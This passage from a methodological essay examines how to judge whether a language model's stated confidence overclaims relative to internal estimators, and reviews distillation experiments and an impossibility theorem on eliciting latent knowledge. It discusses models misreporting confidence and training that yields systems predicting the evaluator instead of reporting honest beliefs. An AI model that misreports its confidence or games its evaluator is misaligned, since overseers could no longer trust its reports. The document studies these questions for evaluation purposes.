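| Fit a latent score | 30%, or 16% to 37% under weaker assumptions | A common cause behind all three |
| Report a verdict per estimator | 20%, 45% and 30% | None |
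| Give only unanimous verdicts | 12% overclaims, 45% not overclaims, 43% undetermined | None, but every estimator must be relevant |

### The case for and against each option

Choosing one estimator makes sense when the evaluation's purpose determines which quantity matters. Sampling consistency is the right choice for testing whether a user would get the same answer on another try, which is what Yona and colleagues mean by confidence. A probe is better for testing whether the hidden states already indicated a likely error.

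The result then applies only to that quantity. With sampling, for example, 20% of the answers overstate how consistently the model gives them. That figure describes confidence in general only if a single factor underlies all the estimators. This option is also open to abuse, since a developer could choose the estimator that gives 20% and a critic the one that gives 45% for the same answers.

Averaging reduces noise if the estimators share one factor and each adds its own distortion. If all three gaps are above 0.20, or none is, the average falls on the same side. When the flags are mixed, the result depends on the sizes of the gaps, so one unsuitable score can decide it. Suppose a model states 0.95 confidence in an answer that it could word in ten equally likely ways. The sampling share and the probe score are both 0.95, but the exact string has a probability of about 0.10. The average is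 0.67, which is 0.28 below the stated confidence, so the answer counts as an overclaim only because it can be worded in several ways.

A model trained to combine several estimators can give a poor one less weight. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) trains a classifier to predict correctness from several uncertainty scores. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) combines stated, latent and consistency-based confidence with the length and ambiguity of the student's response. The scores in these methods don't need to measure the same construct, because different measures can complement one another. But the combined score estimates the chance of being correct, so it can serve as a reference for calibration but not for faithfulness. The second method also takes stated confidence as an input, so comparing its output with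 stated confidence would be circular.

A simple average of the estimators may not predict errors better. Meyer and colleagues averaged stated confidence with agreement among three extra samples. The AUROC rose from 0.956 to 0.973 for DeepSeek Flash and fell from 0.937 to 0.926 for Claude Sonnet 5, but neither change was statistically reliable.

### Fitting a latent score

Medical researchers face a similar problem when no perfect test for a disease exists. One of their methods, latent class analysis, treats the disease as an unobserved state that determines how likely each test is to be positive. Applied to the flags, it gives

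P(pattern) = π · P(pattern | overclaim) + (1 − π) · P(pattern | no overclaim)

where π is the true share of overclaims. The simplest version assumes that the estimators make independent errors, so each conditional probability is a product of three terms, one per estimator.

For the 100 answers, this version gives π = 0.30. In the fitted model, sampling flags 59% of true overclaims and 3% of the other answers. The figures are 87% and 27% for token probability, and 78% and 10% for the probe. The method also gives the probability that an individual answer is a true overclaim, which is 13% if only token probability flags it, 82% if token probability and the probe both do, and over 99% if all three do.

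The model's exact fit to the overlap table is no evidence for it, because it has seven unknowns (π and two rates per estimator) and the table has only seven independent proportions. The same problem arose with one factor and three correlations. The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful, because unusual wording might affect both token probability and the probe. If the errors of those two can be related, every value of π from 0.16 to 0.37 fits the table exactly. Allowing related errors for every pair would give 13 unknowns for the same seven proportions. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes the same problem with three medical tests, where the data cannot determine the full model.

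*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* points out a more basic assumption, that all the tests correspond to the same underlying disease state. Whether confidence estimators share an underlying state is the question in dispute. A latent score is therefore reasonable once other evidence supports a common cause, but fitting one to three sets of flags cannot provide that evidence.

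A majority vote is simpler and flags 28 answers. An evaluator can save computation and get the same 28 by running the third estimator only where the first two disagree. Medical researchers call a similar procedure discrepancy analysis, and *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that experts typically advise against it because its estimates are biased. When the first two tests make the same mistake, the third isn't run, so the mistake goes uncorrected.

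### Separate verdicts and unanimous verdicts

Reporting a separate verdict for each estimator requires no assumption about whether internal confidence is one construct or several. Gani and colleagues report faithfulness this way and recommend using several complementary views. But readers then get three rates and no rule for acting on them, so they may quote whichever suits them.

Requiring the estimators to agree before reaching a verdict is more cautious. *The MASK Benchmark* offers a precedent, because it doesn't count a model as lying when its neutral answers conflict. Counting the 43 undetermined answers as honest gives an overclaim rate of 12%, while dropping them gives 12 out of 57, or 21%. Either rate must be reported with the number of undetermined answers. The share of undetermined answers can also differ between models. Larger models pass the consistency checks in *The MASK Benchmark*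 more often, so a rule that counts inconsistent answers as honest favours small models.

Requiring unanimity also lets any single estimator block a verdict. If sampling consistency is unsuitable, perhaps because post-training has made the model repeat itself, it still blocks a verdict on the ten answers that both other estimators flag.

On the 12 answers that all three estimators flagged, the model stated clearly more confidence than any of the estimates supports. This is evidence of a misreport, but not of an intention to deceive, since a model might simply judge itself badly. Some of the 45 unflagged answers could also be misreports, because all three estimators could overstate the model's credence on the same answer. The true overclaim rate could therefore lie outside the range of 12% to 55%. The range shows how much the verdict depends on the estimator and is not a confidence interval.

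Agreement is also weak evidence that an answer is right. Meyer and colleagues found that all three extra samples supported the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight.

### Objections to reporting a range

An overclaim range of 12% to 55% is too wide for a single score, but it can still support comparisons between models. Suppose a second model has overclaim rates of 10% by sampling, 30% by token probability and 18% by the probe. Its range overlaps with the first model's, but its rate is lower on every estimator, so the ranking doesn't depend on which estimator the evaluator prefers.

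Further measurement can also narrow the range. Only token probability flags 19 of the answers, and the cause may be that the same answer can be worded in several ways. If the evaluator adds up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning and those 19 flags disappear, the upper figure falls from 55% to 36%.

The lenient rule could also excuse a dishonest model if the evaluator published only the 12%. A developer could lower that figure by adding a poor estimator that rarely flags anything, because each extra estimator can only lower the unanimous count or leave it unchanged. The evaluator should therefore fix the list of estimators in advance and justify each one. Which end of the range matters depends on the purpose. An accusation that a model misreports its confidence should rest on the 12%, while someone deciding whether to rely on the model's stated confidence in a dangerous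 setting should plan for the 55%.

The strict rule, which counts an answer as an overclaim if any estimator flags it, has the opposite fault, since it penalizes a model for measurement error. If a model reports its confidence perfectly and each of three estimators independently flags 10% of its answers by mistake, this rule would count 27% of the answers as overclaims. Small samples make this worse. Suppose the true sampling share is 0.70 and the model states 0.70. An evaluator who flags answers when the stated confidence exceeds the sampled share by more than 0.20 will wrongly flag such an answer about 5% of the time with ten samples and 22% of the time with three.

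### What the impossibility theorem covers

A theorem published in June 2026 might seem to make all five options pointless. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ask whether developers can train an AI system to report its beliefs about facts that they cannot observe themselves. They represent the world as a causal diagram and define an answer y to a question about Y as honest if, for every alternative ŷ,

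Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations)

The probabilities come from the system's own model of the world, so an honest answer is the system's best guess.

During training, an evaluator, such as an engineer who labels code as correct or faulty, rewards the answers they believe are correct. A system can earn full reward by giving its own best guess or by predicting the engineer's label. If the engineer labels every training example correctly, both strategies produce the same answers. The answers differ later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

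The main theorem assumes that the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, and that training does not favour any one of the systems that perform optimally on the training examples. Under those assumptions, training may produce a system that predicts the evaluator instead of an honest one, because both behave the same way throughout training. A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every optimal system predicts the evaluator.

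Both theorems assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, and that the system is never wrong about what it directly observes. The companion theorem also requires that the system's answer affects only its reward, and that the best policy changes when the probabilities in the environment change. The main theorem shows that a dishonest system is possible, but not how likely one is.

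This result doesn't favour any of the five options, because it concerns training and they concern measurement in an existing model. Its definition of honesty covers best guesses but not degrees of belief, so, like MASK's, it misses exaggerated certainty. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that a question about degrees of belief would need another definition. They also restrict the theorem to feedback on behaviour and suggest feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, as future research.

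The theorem's reasoning is relevant when developers train a model to state an estimator's value, because the estimator then takes the evaluator's place. If the estimator matches the model's credence on all the training questions, training can't distinguish a model that reports its credence from one that predicts the estimator. If the estimator differs from the credence in a predictable way, the model gets the most reward by stating the estimator's value.

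### Training a model to state an estimator's value

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (April 2026), Cacioli tried to improve the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model that stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions. Cacioli had the model answer each of 2,000 training questions ten times, counted the correct answers, and trained it to state a matching confidence, from 5% for none correct to 95% for all ten. Cacioli had fixed the plan in advance, including a rule to train only on questions whose most frequent answer was correct.

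The planned experiment failed. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The rule had removed 893 questions, most of which had a target of 5%, so almost all the remaining targets were high and the model learned to state high confidence every time.

Cacioli then dropped the rule and trained on all 2,000 questions, which raised the AUROC to 0.774. A control model, trained on the same answers with the targets shuffled, stayed at chance (0.501), so learning the format does not explain the improvement. But the trained model almost always stated a confidence of either 95% or 5%. Answers at 95% were right 77.1% of the time and answers at 5% were right 22.3% of the time, so both values were about 17 or 18 points too extreme. Accuracy was again about 7.5 points lower than before training. This second result is exploratory and comes from one training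 run.

The training targets count correct answers and so require an answer key, although Cacioli describes them as self-consistency. A model that wrongly answered "Sydney" all ten times would have a sampling share of 100% but a training target of 5%. The experiment therefore taught the model to predict its success rate, not its sampling consistency.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) used a probe's scores to train a model to state its confidence. A reasoning model wrote out its reasoning, an answer and a confidence score for each trivia question. A probe trained to predict correctness then scored each answer from the hidden state just before it. The researchers replaced each stated score with the probe's score and trained the base version of the same model on the edited texts. For Qwen3-14B, the calibration error on three other question sets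 fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Training without the replacement left it at 0.522.

Otherwise similar models were also trained on different confidence targets, and each model's stated confidence ended up closest to the scores it was trained on. On the quarter of the data where the original model's stated confidence most exceeded the probe's estimate, the model trained on the probe's scores differed from the probe by 0.16 on average, while a model trained on the original stated scores differed by 0.59. A third model, trained on the share of samples that gave the same answer, learned that score's errors too. On the 13.4% of questions where the probe's estimate was much higher than this share, the share understated accuracy by 0.38.

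An evaluator who used the probe as the reference would therefore rate the first student the most faithful, while one who used the sampling share would probably choose the third. Neither result would show that the student's statements reflect its own credence. The probe was also fitted to the original model, so matching it doesn't show that a student's statements match the student's own hidden states.

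A good teacher also does not remove errors that it shares with the model. In a multiple-choice version, Xi and colleagues looked at questions where the model chose the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options. Every confidence score stayed high, from 0.65 to 0.89, and the probe averaged 0.67.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained one probe to imitate another and left the model's statements unchanged. The teacher read the hidden state after the model had answered and predicted whether the answer was correct. The student read the hidden state before the answer and learned to predict the teacher's score. Across five open models, the student's AUROC on factual questions was 0.731, compared with 0.696 for an ordinary probe before the answer and 0.756 for the teacher. The student predicts better than the ordinary probe and takes less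 compute than the teacher because it doesn't need a generated answer. But if an evaluator found that the student and teacher agreed, the training would be an obvious explanation.

Agreement between two measures is evidence of convergent validity only if they could have disagreed. Training one measure to match another makes disagreement much less likely, even if neither measures confidence. It can also produce agreement with estimators that weren't used in the training. Suppose a model is trained to match a probe, and its stated confidence then correlates 0.90 with the probe. If the probe correlates 0.50 with sampling consistency and the model's errors in copying the probe are random, stated confidence will correlate 0.90 · 0.50 = 0.45 with sampling consistency. Only a correlation clearly above 0.45 would suggest that stated confidence contains information about the model's own samples beyond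 what it copied from the probe.

Such training can still be worthwhile, since users benefit from calibrated statements whatever produces them. Afterward, evaluators can still test calibration fairly by checking stated confidence against correctness on new questions, but they can no longer use the training target as an independent reference for faithfulness.

### A procedure for the evaluation

1. Fix the kind of honesty under test. A contradiction test needs no confidence estimator. A calibration test needs correct answers, and evaluators should check the answer key by hand, because a right answer marked wrong looks exactly like overconfidence. Meyer and colleagues reviewed every apparent error, and measured accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.909 for DeepSeek and from 0.88 to 0.919 for Claude. Only a faithfulness test needs an internal reference, and the evaluator should say what quantity that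 reference represents.

2. Fix the protocol before seeing any results. This covers the estimators, the items on the reporting checklist, the margin for an overclaim and the rule for combining flags. The evaluator should also find out whether developers trained the model's stated confidence on any estimator and exclude that estimator as evidence of faithfulness. The plan should include conditions for giving no verdict. Such a condition stopped Ghosh and colleagues from comparing the base and instruction-tuned models, a comparison that would have produced a misleading rate of 0%.

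3. Check reliability. The evaluator should repeat each measurement, with new samples and with reworded prompts, and estimate how many flags noise alone would produce. Probes also need a control that should fail. Ghosh and colleagues applied theirs to the input layer at the last prompt token, which holds no information about the particular question, and dropped one of their 30 model-task combinations because the AUROC there was 0.634 instead of about 0.5.

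4. Measure agreement within each dataset, using raw scores, since pooling and separate calibration can both inflate it. If the three estimators in the example flagged answers independently, all three would flag about 3 of the 100 answers, so 12 looks like strong agreement. But suppose half the questions are hard and half easy. If sampling, token probability and the probe flag 36%, 80% and 56% of the hard ones and 4%, 10% and 4% of the easy ones, the overall rates are still 20%, 45% and 30%. Independent flags within each half would then produce about 8 unanimous flags.

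5. Report the verdicts together with their dependence on the estimator. For the invented evaluation, the report would give the three separate rates, the 12 unanimous overclaims and the 43 undetermined answers, and it would repeat the counts with a smaller and a larger margin than 0.20. It would call a difference between two models robust only if the difference has the same direction under every estimator and exceeds the noise found in step 3. A latent estimate such as 30% belongs in the report only if step 4 and experiments on the model support a common cause, and it should appear with the range that weaker assumptions allow.
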